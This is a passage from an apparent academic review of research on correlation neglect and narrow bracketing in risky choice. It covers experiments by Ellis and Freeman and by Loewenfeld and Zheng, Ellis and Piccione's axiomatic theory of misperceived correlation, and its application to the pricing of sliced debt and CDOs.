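Correlated gambles remove that protection. Any narrow bracketer who is not risk-neutral will choose a dominated combination in some series of choices between correlated gambles, because they ignore all correlations between gambles in different choices. Rabin and Weizsäcker derive this from de Finetti's Dutch-book theorem, a result about bettors whose separate bets add up to a sure loss. Tversky and Kahneman's problem is more striking because people choose a dominated combination even though the gambles are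 uncorrelated.

### Bracketing and neglect in one model

Zhang describes the two habits in the same notation. For two gambles that pay money at the same time, a narrow bracketer's value for the package is

CE(P₁) + CE(P₂)

where P₁ and P₂ are the marginal distributions of the two gambles and CE is the certainty equivalent. The person turns each gamble into a sure sum and then adds the sums. The joint distribution does not appear in the formula, so a change in correlation cannot change the value. A person who neglects correlation also uses only the marginal distributions, but combines them into chances for each total before applying utility. Both people are indifferent between a package and an independent package with the same marginal distributions. Zhang calls this property the axiom of correlation neglect. Narrow bracketing of both gambles always satisfies the axiom, but a person can satisfy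 it without bracketing at all.

In Zhang's model, a person can also bracket only one of the two gambles. In one version, the person takes each payoff of the first gamble, adds the certainty equivalent of the second gamble given that payoff, and then computes the expected utility of these sums. This person therefore does use the correlation. The next table adds both kinds of bracketing to the earlier values for the coin bets.

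| Pair | Correct value | Correlation neglect | Narrow bracketing of both bets | Narrow bracketing of the second bet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 50 | 72.9 | 50 | 50 |
| Independent | 72.9 | 72.9 | 50 | 65.5 |
| Hedged | 100 | 72.9 | 50 | 100 |

Someone who brackets both bets values every pair at 50, because each bet alone is worth 25. This happens to be right for the matched pair, which is equivalent to one bet with double the payoff. Under square-root utility, doubling the payoff doubles the certainty equivalent. Someone who brackets only the second bet values the hedged pair correctly, because the second bet involves no risk once they know what the first pays. They undervalue the independent pair, because the second bet is still risky and they judge that risk without counting what the first bet has paid.

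The difference matters when people can trade the bets separately. Suppose a person holds both hedged bets and can exchange each for a sure 30. A narrow bracketer compares 30 with 25, exchanges both bets and ends up with 60. Someone who neglects correlation compares the totals, valuing the two bets at 72.9, one bet plus 30 at about 71.2, and two exchanges at 60. They keep both bets and receive 100 whichever way the coin lands, which is the best choice but made for the wrong reason. If the bets are matched instead, both people make the same choices as before, and both are wrong. The person who neglects correlation keeps a pair worth only 50, and the narrow bracketer again has 60. The best choice is to exchange just one bet, which gives a total worth 71.2.

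Correlation neglect and narrow bracketing cannot be told apart in a person with constant absolute risk aversion. For this person, the certainty equivalent of two independent gambles held together is exactly the sum of their separate certainty equivalents, so either habit leads to the same value for any given package. The habits are also nearly indistinguishable in someone with square-root utility who counts 10,000 in the bank as part of their wealth, since either one leads this person to value any pair of the coin bets at about 99.88. Experiments can separate the habits only because many people judge small gambles as if they had little other wealth.

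Other theorists draw the boundary differently. According to Zhang, Vorjohann's 2020 model of bracketing includes correlation neglect, and Camara derives narrow bracketing from limits on computation. Zhang treats correlation neglect and narrow bracketing as shortcuts that reduce the work of evaluating several risks. Zhang therefore leaves out models that average a narrow and a broad evaluation, because computing both would take more work than computing either one.

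### Testing how a person brackets

Tversky and Kahneman's problem can show that someone does not look at the totals, but not whether they bracket narrowly or do something else. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, designed an experiment that could contradict either broad or narrow bracketing. Like Eyster and Weizsäcker's twinned problems, it requires no assumptions about how much risk a person will accept.

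In the version with risk, 99 students in Canada went through five rounds, one of which counted for payment. Some rounds had two parts whose payoffs were added together. In the first part of one such round, students divided 10 tokens between an asset that paid $1 per token if a die showed 1 to 3 and an asset that paid $1.20 per token if it showed 4 to 6. In the second part, they divided 16 tokens between similar assets that both paid $1 per token. In other rounds, students saw each of these parts alone.

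A narrow bracketer should divide the tokens the same way whether a part appears alone or beside another. Allowing for an error of one token, 44 of the 99 students did so in every comparison. A student choosing at random would have had a 0.4 per cent chance of doing the same.

A student who looks at the totals should use the first part to buy the asset that pays on high rolls, because it pays $1.20 only there, and get the money for low rolls from the second part. A student who instead splits the tokens evenly in both parts receives $13 on a low roll and $14 on a high one. Putting all 10 tokens of the first part in the high-roll asset and dividing the second part 13 to 3 in favour of the low-roll asset would pay $13 on a low roll and $15 on a high one. Only 8 of the 99 students avoided this kind of loss in both two-part rounds, again allowing for an error of one token.

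These results do not by themselves rule out correlation neglect, because the same die decided both parts. Suppose a student with square-root utility understands each part correctly but treats the two as if separate rolls decided them. This student would see no way to offset one part with the other, so they would split the second part evenly. In the first part, they would put 3 tokens in the low-roll asset, compared with 5 when that part appears alone. They would fail the test for people who look at the totals and nearly pass the one for narrow bracketers.

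Two companion experiments without risk make this explanation less plausible. In one, students divided money between two anonymous people. In the other, they bought fictitious apples and oranges, and a known formula converted their purchases into pay. In each of the three experiments, 40 to 43 per cent of the students made choices consistent with narrow bracketing, and at most 15 per cent made choices consistent with looking at the totals. Correlation can't affect a choice between apples and oranges, so narrow bracketing must be a separate habit.

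Ellis and Freeman then matched each student to the model that best predicted their choices, adjusting for how many choices each model would allow. They classified 73 per cent of the students as narrow bracketers, 14 per cent as people who look at the totals and 5 per cent as something in between. These figures come from the 2020 version; the *American Economic Review* published the paper in 2024.

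According to Ellis and Freeman, a narrow bracketer understands each option but misses which combinations are available, whereas someone who misperceives correlation knows the available combinations but is wrong about what they pay. By this account, the twinned problems of Eyster and Weizsäcker test for misperceived correlation, because each is a single decision that already includes both assets. A person could still judge the assets one at a time within that decision, and their portfolio would then reflect both narrow bracketing and misperceived correlation.

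### Correlation between options when a person gets only one

So far the correlation has been between gambles that a person holds together. Options can also be correlated when the person can choose only one of them. Under expected utility theory, this second kind of correlation makes no difference, because the value of each option depends only on its own payoffs and their probabilities.

Expected utility theory recommends that a person's choices stay the same when the correlation between rival options changes. But if they stay the same when the correlation inside a package changes, the person may be neglecting something important.

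An experiment in *Salience or event-splitting?* (Loewenfeld and Zheng, 2025) uses two rival bets. The riskier bet has a 33 per cent chance of paying 125, and the safer bet has a 34 per cent chance of paying 120. Otherwise they pay nothing. The table shows the chance of each combination of payoffs when the bets are matched as closely as possible and when they are independent.

| Relation between the bets | Riskier pays 125, safer 120 | Riskier pays 125, safer 0 | Both pay 0 | Riskier pays 0, safer 120 |
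|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 33% | 0% | 66% | 1% |
| Independent | 11.2% | 21.8% | 44.2% | 22.8% |

An expected-utility maximiser who prefers the riskier bet in the first row must also prefer it in the second, since neither bet has changed.

### Why regret and salience make the rival matter

Regret theory drops this requirement. It assumes that people compare what they receive with what they would have received from the other option. As He (2024), in *Essays in Preferences under Uncertainty*, writes it, a person takes the first option if the sum over all states of

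p × Q(u(x) − u(y))

is at least zero. Here p is the chance of the state, x and y are the payoffs of the two options in it, u is utility, and Q is a function that measures regret or joy. Q is increasing and treats a loss as the exact opposite of an equal gain. If Q is a straight line, the formula ranks the options as expected utility does. The theory's best-known predictions come from a Q that grows faster than the difference itself, so that one large regret outweighs several small ones.

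Suppose that utility equals money and Q squares each difference while keeping its sign. When the bets are matched, the riskier bet pays 5 more 33% of the time, which adds 0.33 × 25, or about 8, in its favor. It pays 120 less 1% of the time, which adds 0.01 × 14,400, or 144, in favor of the safer bet, so the person chooses the safer bet. When the bets are independent, large differences occur often in both directions. The total is about 3,406 for the riskier bet and 3,280 for the safer one, so the person chooses the riskier bet.

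Salience theory makes the same prediction, based on attention. People give extra weight to states in which the payoffs of the two options contrast sharply. In the version that Loewenfeld and Zheng describe, the person ranks the states by how much they stand out and multiplies each state's weight by a number between 0 and 1 for every step down the ranking. Suppose that number is a half and utility again equals money. When the bets are matched, the state that stands out most is the one where the riskier bet pays nothing and the safer one pays 120. It adds 1.2 in favor of the safer bet, while the state with 125 against 120 adds only about 0.8 in favor of the riskier one. When the bets are independent, the state with 125 against nothing stands out most. It adds about 27 in favor of the riskier bet, while the state with nothing against 120 adds about 14 in favor of the safer one, so the person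 again switches from the safer bet to the riskier one.

Regret theory and salience theory both predict that people respond to a correlation that they should ignore under expected utility theory. Loewenfeld and Zheng explain that the original form of regret theory is a special case of salience theory when a person chooses between two options.

### Correlation or the number of columns?

In several experiments, people chose the riskier bet more often when the two bets were independent than when they were matched, which appeared to confirm the prediction. But the experimenters usually showed the bets in a table with one column for each state, so changing the correlation also changed the number of columns. The matched bets above need three columns and the independent bets need four. The fourth column repeats the riskier bet's 125 and the safer bet's zero. If seeing a payoff twice makes people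 give it more weight, the riskier bet will look better for reasons unrelated to regret or contrast. Starmer and Sugden had found such event-splitting effects in tests of regret theory in 1993.

Loewenfeld and Zheng separated the two explanations in an experiment with 296 undergraduates at Renmin University in Beijing. About half saw the usual tables, with three columns for matched bets and four for independent ones. The other half always saw five columns. For the bets above, the five columns contained these payoffs:

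| | 11.2% | 21.8% | 44.2% | 21.8% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier bet | 125 | 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safer bet, matched | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Safer bet, independent | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

Moving from matched to independent bets rearranges the safer bet's payoffs but doesn't change how often each one appears, so any change in this group's choices must come from the correlation. The students faced three pairs of bets with this structure. The next table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share who chose the riskier bet when the bets went from matched to independent.

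| Pair of bets | Effect of correlation alone | Additional effect of splitting columns |
|---|---|---|
| 125 or 0 against 120 or 0 | +10.9 | +34.8 |
| 95 or 5 against 76 or 5 | −1.4 | +25.5 |
| 145 or 22 against 104 or 22 | −13.6 | +41.8 |
| All three together | −1.4 | +34.0 |

The correlation alone had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction for the first pair and in the opposite direction for the third, but no effect on average. Splitting the columns raised the share who chose the riskier bet by a quarter or more in every pair.

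A second part of the experiment supports the event-splitting explanation less well. It used pairs of bets with the same average and variance but opposite skewness, such as a 64 per cent chance of 135 and otherwise 60, against a 64 per cent chance of 81 and otherwise 156. An earlier study by Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster had found that people chose the second kind of bet, with its rare high payoff, more often when the two bets were negatively correlated. With the usual tables, Loewenfeld and Zheng found the reverse. The share choosing that bet fell from 56 per cent under positive correlation to 42 per cent under negative correlation. With the number of columns held constant, the shares were 53 and 51 per cent, not a significant difference. Loewenfeld and Zheng attribute the fall to event-splitting, but by their own reasoning, seeing a payoff twice should have moved choices towards the earlier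 study's result. The experiment therefore did not reproduce the earlier finding, and it does not show what caused that finding.

Event-splitting is less of a concern for the paired problems on packages, because Eyster and Weizsäcker showed participants four equally likely states in both problems of each pair.

### Who responds to the rival's payoffs

*Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (Loewenfeld and Zheng, 2026) looked for differences between individuals. Most subjects did not respond to the correlation between rival options. A minority did, but in the opposite direction to the one regret and salience theory predict. This minority was large enough to move the average choices in that direction too. Loewenfeld's doctoral thesis, *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making* (2024), which includes an earlier version of the study, reports that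 sorting subjects into groups produced no group that behaved as the two theories predict.

Two bets with the same marginal distribution illustrate this opposite pattern. The first pays 10 if a die lands on one or two, 20 on three or four, and 30 on five or six. The second pays 20, 30 and 10 on the same rolls. Both bets offer the same chances of the same payoffs, so an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between them. The second pays 10 more in two of the three cases and 20 less in the other. Regret theory emphasises large differences, so it predicts a preference for the first bet. Someone whose sensitivity fades as differences grow prefers the second, because it pays more than the first more often than it pays less.

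The minority's choices fit this fading sensitivity. In an earlier version of the study, Loewenfeld and Zheng (2023) report that these subjects kept to the pattern even when it meant choosing a first-order stochastically dominated option. In the die example, this would mean still taking the rival even if every payoff of the first bet rose by 1. These subjects may care about payoff differences, or they may pick whichever option is more likely to pay more. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Correlation sensitivity*, registered a further laboratory experiment to distinguish between these explanations and completed it in October 2024.

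Part of the effect also comes from the layout of the choice. In the 2026 article, subjects deliberately compared payoffs within a state, but they also responded to which payoffs the display happened to put next to each other. Deliberate comparison had a slightly stronger effect.

He's evidence is more favourable to the two theories. He derived conditions that regret theory and salience theory must each satisfy, and tested them online with 800 participants. Average choices supported both theories, but participants violated the main predictions at rates of 39 to 72 per cent. He's questions varied the payoffs or the probabilities of the states, so they tested the theories' internal structure. The results do not overturn the finding that most people ignore the correlation between rival options when the display stays constant.

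### Treating rivals as if they were a package

People can also make the opposite mistake and look for a hedge where none exists. In probability matching, a person who chooses repeatedly between two bets picks each bet in proportion to its chance of winning. Suppose one bet wins 70 per cent of the time and the other wins whenever the first loses. Someone who always chooses the first bet wins 70 per cent of the time, but someone who chooses it at random 70 per cent of the time, and the other bet otherwise, wins only 58 per cent.

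The laboratory study *Does correlation matter in probability matching?* (2024) varied the correlation between rival bets to find out why people match probabilities. If they choose at random because of errors or unusual tastes, the correlation should not matter. It did matter, and the study concludes that the vast majority of subjects randomised deliberately because they wrongly saw an opportunity to hedge. They paid attention to the correlation even though it could not help them, since each choice gave them only one bet. People who overlook correlation in a portfolio are therefore unlikely to do so because they can never see that one bet wins when another loses.

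*Correlation Neglect in Risky Choice* (Vitaku, 2024) is a registered trial about choosing between rival lotteries, not holding a package of them, although its title suggests a direct test of the subject. Vitaku planned to have 300 subjects choose one of two correlated lotteries, drawn as wheels that spin together and stop at the same angle. Half would see the wheels one state at a time and half one lottery at a time, while a device tracked their eye movements. The registration mentions missed hedges in portfolios as a motive, but each subject would hold only one lottery, so ignoring the correlation would not be an error under expected utility theory. The results could still show whether attention to states changes people's choices between rivals. The registry entry, last updated in April 2024, lists no results, data or paper.

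## How misperceived correlation produces inconsistent preferences

A person who values the same payoffs differently in two packages violates Monotonicity, and many habits can lead to that. Ellis and Piccione (*American Economic Review*, 2017) worked out which violations a wrong belief about correlation can explain, and what someone with such a belief will choose in other situations.

### Bets in Celsius and Fahrenheit

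Ellis and Piccione build the theory around the two temperature bets that together always pay 100. The Celsius bet pays 100 if tomorrow's high is below 30 degrees Celsius, and the Fahrenheit bet pays 100 if it is at least 86 degrees Fahrenheit, which is the same temperature. Someone who cannot convert between the scales may correctly judge each bet's chance of paying and still think it possible that both will pay, or that neither will. If they dislike risk, they will prefer a sure 100 to the pair.

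Monotonicity rules out that preference, because the pair and the sure 100 pay the same in every state. But dropping Monotonicity altogether would also allow a person to prefer a sure 49 plus a sure 50 to a sure 100, which no confusion about temperatures could explain. Ellis and Piccione therefore replace Monotonicity with a weaker requirement that permits the first preference and forbids the second.

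### The axioms

In the theory, a person ranks packages of assets, and each asset has a fixed payoff in each state. Wording distinguishes assets, so the same bet stated in Celsius and in Fahrenheit counts as two assets. The person also ranks lotteries over packages. For example, a coin toss might decide whether they get both temperature bets or only the Celsius bet. The toss selects a whole package before the weather determines what that package pays.

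Let p, q and r be lotteries over packages, and let p ≽ q mean that the person finds p at least as good as q. The lottery αp + (1 − α)r gives the person p with chance α and r otherwise. The theory has four axioms:

- Weak order: the person can compare any two lotteries, so p ≽ q or q ≽ p, and the comparisons are consistent, so p ≽ q and q ≽ r together imply p ≽ r.
- Continuity: small changes in probability do not make preferences jump. For any p, q and r, the values of α at which αp + (1 − α)q ≽ r form a closed set, meaning one that includes its boundary points, and so do the values at which r ≽ αp + (1 − α)q.
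- Independence: for any α above 0 and up to 1, p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides does not change the ranking.
- Weak Monotonicity: if pₓ ≽ qₓ for every plausible realization x, then p ≽ q.

A plausible realization x assigns each asset in p or q one of its possible payoffs, whether or not those payoffs can occur together. The two temperature bets have four plausible realizations, including the two impossible ones in which both bets pay or neither does. Given x, p becomes a simple lottery over sums of money, written pₓ. An asset that appears in both p and q has the same payoff in both.

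The first three axioms are those of ordinary expected utility theory. The fourth is new, and it has a simple form when the person compares a package of two assets, b and c, with a single asset a. The package must be at least as good as a if the lowest payoffs of b and c add up to at least the highest payoff of a. Likewise, a must be at least as good as the package if the lowest payoff of a is at least the sum of the highest payoffs of b and c.

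Under these conditions, no one can prefer 49 plus 50 to 100. The conditions allow either preference between the pair of temperature bets and 100, because a person who cannot convert between temperature scales can imagine the pair paying anything from 0 to 200. But a person who already holds the pair must still want an extra 100, since that raises the total whatever the two bets pay.

Weak Monotonicity has stronger implications for lotteries. Ellis and Piccione compare two coin tosses. The first gives the person both temperature bets or nothing, and the second gives them either the Celsius bet or the Fahrenheit bet. If only one bet pays, each toss offers an even chance of 100, and if neither pays, both tosses are worthless. If both bets pay, the first toss offers an even chance of 200 and the second a sure 100. A risk-averse person must therefore find the second toss at least as good, however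 confused they are about the conversion, and a risk-seeking person must find the first at least as good.

### Expected utility over impossible states

Ellis and Piccione prove that a person satisfies the four axioms if and only if they act as if maximising expected utility over an enlarged set of states. In the ordinary set, a state is one temperature, which decides every bet. In the enlarged set, every asset has its own copy of the states, so a state is a list of temperatures, one for each asset, and the temperatures can disagree. The value of a package of assets a₁ to aₙ is the sum, over all such lists, of

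π(ω₁, …, ωₙ) × u(a₁(ω₁) + … + aₙ(ωₙ))

where u is utility and π is the chance the person gives to the list. The value of a lottery over packages is the average of the packages' values. A person who understands everything gives no weight to lists in which the temperatures differ. A person who neglects correlation multiplies the separate chances of the entries.

Suppose that each temperature bet has an even chance of paying. Someone with square-root utility and no other wealth knows this, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that both bets will pay and a 10 per cent chance that neither will. For this person, the expected utility of the pair is 0.1 × 14.14 + 0.8 × 10, or 9.41, the same as that of a certain payment of about 88.6. They would therefore sell the pair for 90 to someone who can convert temperatures and so knows that it always pays 100.

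The proof infers the person's beliefs from their choices. Choices among lotteries over sure sums satisfy the usual axioms, so the standard theorem provides a utility function that fits them. Ellis and Piccione then write down the expected utility of every lottery over packages in every conceivable combination of payoffs. The table below shows these expected utilities for the temperature bets under square-root utility. The last column uses the beliefs of the person who values the pair at 88.6.

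| Lottery | Both bets pay | Only Celsius pays | Only Fahrenheit pays | Neither pays | Average with weights 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both bets | 14.1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9.41 |
| Celsius bet | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Fahrenheit bet | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Coin toss: both bets or nothing | 7.1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.71 |
| Coin toss: one bet or the other | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

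By Weak Monotonicity, one lottery is at least as good as another if its numbers are at least as high in every column. Two lotteries with identical rows are therefore equally good, so the row contains everything about a lottery that matters to the person. Ellis and Piccione then give each row a score, which is the expected utility of some lottery over sure sums that the person finds exactly as good. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, the row for the toss is the average of their rows and, by Independence, its score is the average of their scores. By Weak Monotonicity, a score never falls when the numbers in its row rise.

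Any score with these two properties is a weighted average of the columns, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. The weights are the person's beliefs. In the example, only the weights 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 give a score of 5 for each bet alone and 9.41 for the pair. The complete proof must also extend the scores to rows that no actual lottery produces, which Ellis and Piccione do with standard theorems.

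The four axioms alone do not guarantee that a person judges single bets consistently. Someone could give the Celsius and Fahrenheit bets a 60 per cent chance each of paying. Even if they were risk-neutral, they would value the pair at 120, but their mistake would concern the chances of the bets themselves. Ellis and Piccione exclude this mistake with a further axiom, Simple Monotonicity, which requires that two single assets with the same payoff in every state be equally good. A person who satisfies it has the same beliefs about every copy of the states. They may still misjudge correlation, as a ratings agency might judge correctly how likely each bond is to default but misjudge how likely the bonds are to default together.

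Correlation neglect satisfies all five axioms in Ellis and Piccione's theory, where the draw selects a whole package and leaves the relations among its assets unchanged. In Zhang's model, it violates Independence. A package in that model is a joint distribution, so an even chance of two wins or two losses is the same as the matched pair of coin bets, which someone who neglects correlation treats as an independent pair. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, extend Zhang's approach to any number of sources of risk, again without requiring Independence.

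### What one wrong belief implies

The person in the theory has a single set of beliefs, so their mistakes must be consistent with each other. Suppose there is also a bet that pays 100 if the high is below 86 degrees Fahrenheit. It pays exactly when the Celsius bet does, so the two together are worth 50, like the matched coin bets. If the person from the example sees that the new bet and the Fahrenheit bet offset each other, since both use the same scale, they think there is a 40 per cent chance that the Celsius bet and the new bet both pay, and a 40 per cent chance that neither does. They therefore value the matched pair at about 58.6 instead of 50.

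The same belief that makes them undervalue the hedge by 11.4 makes them overvalue the matched pair by 8.6. Ellis and Piccione show that this connection holds for every risk-averse person of this kind. Anyone who underestimates how well two assets offset each other must also underestimate the risk of the opposite combination, so an experimenter who observes one mistake can test for the other.

Ellis and Piccione also describe a market with three assets. One pays 1 in the first of two states, another pays 1 in the second, and a safe asset pays 1 in both. The safe asset costs as much as the other two combined, so a trader who understands the assets does not care whether they hold the safe asset or the other two. A risk-averse trader who thinks the two risky assets might both pay, or neither, never holds both. Exchanging equal amounts of the two for the safe asset would cost nothing, and it would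 seem to them to reduce the risk without lowering the average payoff. Ellis and Piccione call this a flight to safety, although the trader gains no safety from it.

### Which assets a person understands together

Most cases don't require a separate copy of the states for each asset. For example, anyone can see that the original Celsius bet and a bet that pays 100 if the high is at least 30 degrees Celsius together pay a sure 100, because no conversion is involved. Ellis and Piccione therefore sort assets into understanding classes. All assets in a class share one copy of the states, so the person always relates them correctly and can misjudge only how assets in different classes are related. For the temperature bets, two classes are enough, one for each scale, and a state in the enlarged set is a pair of temperatures.

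The experimenter infers the classes from people's choices. A person understands a set of assets if their choices obey Weak Monotonicity even when the experimenter excludes every realization that could not occur within that set. Excluding these makes the requirement stronger, since fewer realizations have to favour a lottery before the person must prefer it. In the example, someone who finds the two Celsius bets exactly as good as 100, but does not find the Celsius and Fahrenheit bets as good as 100, understands how the two Celsius bets are related but not how the Celsius and Fahrenheit bets are.

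To recover the classes fully, Ellis and Piccione assume that every asset belongs to a rich set that the person understands. If a rich set contains bets on two events, it also contains bets on either event happening, on both happening, and so on. There is then one coarsest valid grouping of the assets, and every other valid grouping only splits its classes into smaller ones.

Classes can overlap, and a sure payment belongs to all of them. For example, someone who knows that water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit, but does not know how the scales otherwise compare, can relate any bet on frost to bets on either scale. In a financial market, a natural grouping would put each share in its own class, along with all the options on it.

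The classes also limit how the theory can explain learning. A person may prefer an index fund to the 500 shares it contains, held in the right proportions. If someone tells them that the two are identical, they should become indifferent. In the theory, they can do so only by revising their beliefs about how all the shares move together, and Ellis and Piccione acknowledge that this asks a lot of a person who had misperceived those relations.

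### When the theory reduces to ordinary expected utility

In this theory, a person satisfies full Monotonicity if and only if one understanding class contains every asset. A single class is sufficient because the same state then determines every payoff, so a package that pays at least as much in every state has at least as high an expected utility.

Conversely, suppose the person satisfies Monotonicity and the Celsius class contains a bet for every possible pattern of payoffs across temperatures. Then for any package, including one with Fahrenheit bets, a single Celsius asset pays the same in every state. By Monotonicity, the person is indifferent between the package and that asset, whose value depends only on their beliefs about the Celsius temperature. The person therefore values every package using one set of beliefs over the true states, as in ordinary expected utility theory, and impossible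 combinations do not affect their choices.

This result justifies using repackaged payoffs as a test. In the theory, if a wrong belief about correlation influences any choice, there are two packages with identical payoffs that the person values differently. A null result would not rule out wrong beliefs, however. Someone whose choices always satisfy Monotonicity, such as a risk-neutral person who judges each bet correctly, might still hold wrong beliefs about correlation that do not affect their choices.

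### Why beliefs are sometimes impossible to recover

How much an observer can learn about someone's beliefs depends on the shape of their utility. For the two temperature bets, once the chance of each bet alone is fixed, the value of the pair is a constant plus

π(both pay) × [u(200) + u(0) − 2u(100)]

With square-root utility, the bracket is about −5.86. A valuation of 88.6 has a utility 0.586 below that of a sure 100, so this person must believe there is a 10 per cent chance that both bets pay. For a risk-neutral person the bracket is zero, so beliefs about the joint chance don't affect the valuation.

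A person with quadratic utility cares only about the average and variance of the total, so the relationship between assets affects their choices only through pairwise correlations. Suppose two coins decide three bets of 100. One bet pays if the first coin lands heads, one pays if the second lands heads, and one pays if the coins match. Any two of these bets are independent, but the three together are not, because they pay 300 a quarter of the time and 100 otherwise. Three independent bets would pay 0, 100, 200 or 300 with chances of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Both packages have an average of 150 and a variance of 7,500. A person with quadratic utility would therefore value the coin package the same whether they understood it or thought all three bets were independent, and their choices could not reveal which was true.

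With square-root utility, the coin package is worth about 140 and three independent bets are worth about 126, so the same person's valuation would give the belief away. The three-bet counterpart of the bracket above is

u(x + y + z) − u(x + y) − u(x + z) − u(y + z) + u(x) + u(y) + u(z) − u(0)

where x, y and z are what the bets pay. This sum is zero for every quadratic utility function. More generally, if utility is a polynomial of degree N, Ellis and Piccione show that choices depend only on beliefs about up to N understanding classes at a time. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1909 that a continuous function makes a sum of this kind vanish for all payoffs only if it is a polynomial. For any other continuous utility function, there are payoffs that bring out the person's belief about any number of classes, so an observer with enough choices could recover all the beliefs. That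 covers many of the functions economists use most, including those with constant absolute risk aversion.

### Slicing one bond into two claims

The same result explains why even risk-neutral people can misprice senior and junior claims on a package. A senior claim on the first 50 of the total x pays the smaller of x and 50, and the junior claim pays any excess over 50. Neither payoff is a polynomial in x, so every feature of the joint distribution can affect what the claims seem to be worth.

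A bond pays 100 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. A package contains two half-shares of this bond, each of which pays 50 when the bond pays. A person who neglects correlation treats the half-shares as if they came from two separate bonds.

| Total paid by the package | True chance | Chance under neglect | Senior claim receives | Junior claim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 50 | 50 |
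| 50 | 0 | 0.18 | 50 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Each claim is worth 45 on average, but someone who neglects the correlation believes the senior claim is worth 49.5 (50 × 0.99) and the junior claim 40.5 (50 × 0.81).

The two claims are in fact identical, since both pay 50 when the bond pays and nothing when it fails. A trader who sees this can charge the neglector 49.5 for a promise to pay whatever the senior claim pays, and buy the junior claim for 40.5. The junior claim pays exactly what the trader owes on the promise, so the trader keeps 9 without risk. Ellis and Piccione note that, according to Michael Lewis, a Morgan Stanley trader took the opposite positions and lost over $9 billion.

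In Ellis and Piccione's mixture for people who partly see the correlation, χ is the weight on the truth. For two assets in different classes, the belief is

π(ω₁, ω₂) = χ × q(ω₁ and ω₂ both occur) + (1 − χ) × q(ω₁) × q(ω₂)

where q gives the true chances. The first term is zero unless ω₁ and ω₂ are the same state. At χ = 1 the person satisfies Monotonicity, and at χ = 0 they neglect correlation completely. The person who valued the temperature pair at 88.6 has a χ of 0.6.

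In the bond example, the senior claim seems to be worth 49.5 − 4.5χ and the junior claim 40.5 + 4.5χ. If χ is 0.3, which matches the 30 per cent correlation in Lewis's story, they seem to be worth 48.15 and 41.85. Cutting the bond into more pieces makes the misjudgement worse. With ten pieces, someone who neglects correlation completely is almost certain that the total will be about 90, and values the claims at close to 50 and 40.

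A person can also see some common causes and miss others. Ellis and Piccione include a special case in which someone knows that a broad event affects all the assets but treats the assets as independent given whether that event happens. Such an investor might understand that a recession hurts every mortgage bond but overlook other factors the bonds share during a recession.

### From one bond to the market for sliced debt

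Ellis and Piccione use their example to illustrate what may have gone wrong with collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), pools of debts that banks sell in slices. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) works through a similar case with two bonds that each have a 10 per cent chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 1 per cent of the time. If they are perfectly correlated, it fails 10 per cent of the time, as often as each bond.

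Banks also pooled and sliced the riskier slices again. If the bonds default independently, the junior claim on two bonds fails 19 per cent of the time, but a senior claim on two such junior claims from separate pools fails only 3.6 per cent of the time. If all the bonds default together, all these claims fail 10 per cent of the time, so the second round of slicing makes a risky claim look safe only to someone who misjudges the correlation.

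The effect is less stark in larger pools. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5 per cent chance of default. The senior slice of each pool lost money only after losses exceeded 12 per cent of the pool, and it held its value well even when the assumed correlation was wrong. They also simulated a second pool made from the middle slices of the first 40, and its slices were much more sensitive to such errors. Raising the correlation of defaults within the original pools from 20 to 60 per cent cut the expected payoff of the second pool's middle slice by 25 per cent.

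But doubling each bond's chance of default, with the correlation unchanged, halved that slice's expected payoff. The crash in these securities therefore does not by itself show that investors misjudged correlation. They may have misjudged the individual loans, and Coval and colleagues report that both kinds of error occurred.

Disagreement about correlation can also be a reason to create such securities. Ellis, Piccione and Zhang (2022), in *Equilibrium securitization with diverse beliefs*, study risk-neutral traders who cannot sell short. Suppose that in the bond example one trader neglects correlation and another knows that the two half-shares come from the same bond. Both would pay 45 for either half-share and 90 for the package. If the issuer slices the package, the neglector would pay up to 49.5 for the senior claim and the other trader up to 45 for the junior one. The issuer can then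 earn 94.5, which is more than either trader thinks the package is worth, although they agree about every asset in it.

Ellis and colleagues prove that this holds widely when traders agree about each asset but disagree about the correlation. If traders instead agree about the correlation but disagree about single assets, pooling does not help the issuer. For instance, two traders may agree that one of two independent assets is better but disagree about which. They then value each asset differently but agree on the value of a pool with equal shares of both, so an issuer who wants to profit from disagreement would rather sell slices of each asset separately.

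Ellis and colleagues cite evidence that professionals differ on correlation. In a 2013 study by Griffin and co-authors, the default correlations that Moody's and S&P assumed for the same CDO deal differed by 57.2 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the default probabilities. A 2017 study by Nickerson and Griffin argues that both agencies understated the correlation parameter by a factor of four on average, even after the financial crisis. The agencies did not assume independence, so their assumptions come closer to a low χ than to complete neglect. They also had a financial incentive to assume low correlations, apart from any misperception. Structured products brought in 44 per cent of Moody's revenue in 2006, according to Coval and colleagues.

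### Limits of the theory

The theory describes a pattern in people's choices without specifying its cause. A person may not know how to convert temperatures, may not want to spend the effort, or may be sure of a conversion that is wrong. People in all three situations can have the same preferences, and Ellis and Piccione present this neutrality about psychology as a key feature of their approach. It also means that a teacher or an adviser could not work out what to correct from a good fit to someone's choices.

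The theory cannot explain some choices, such as those of the students who bought the worse asset in Eyster and Weizsäcker's Choice 10, provided they understood how different amounts of the same asset are related. A sizeable minority therefore violated the axiom that separates misperceived correlation from other mistakes, even in a very simple problem.

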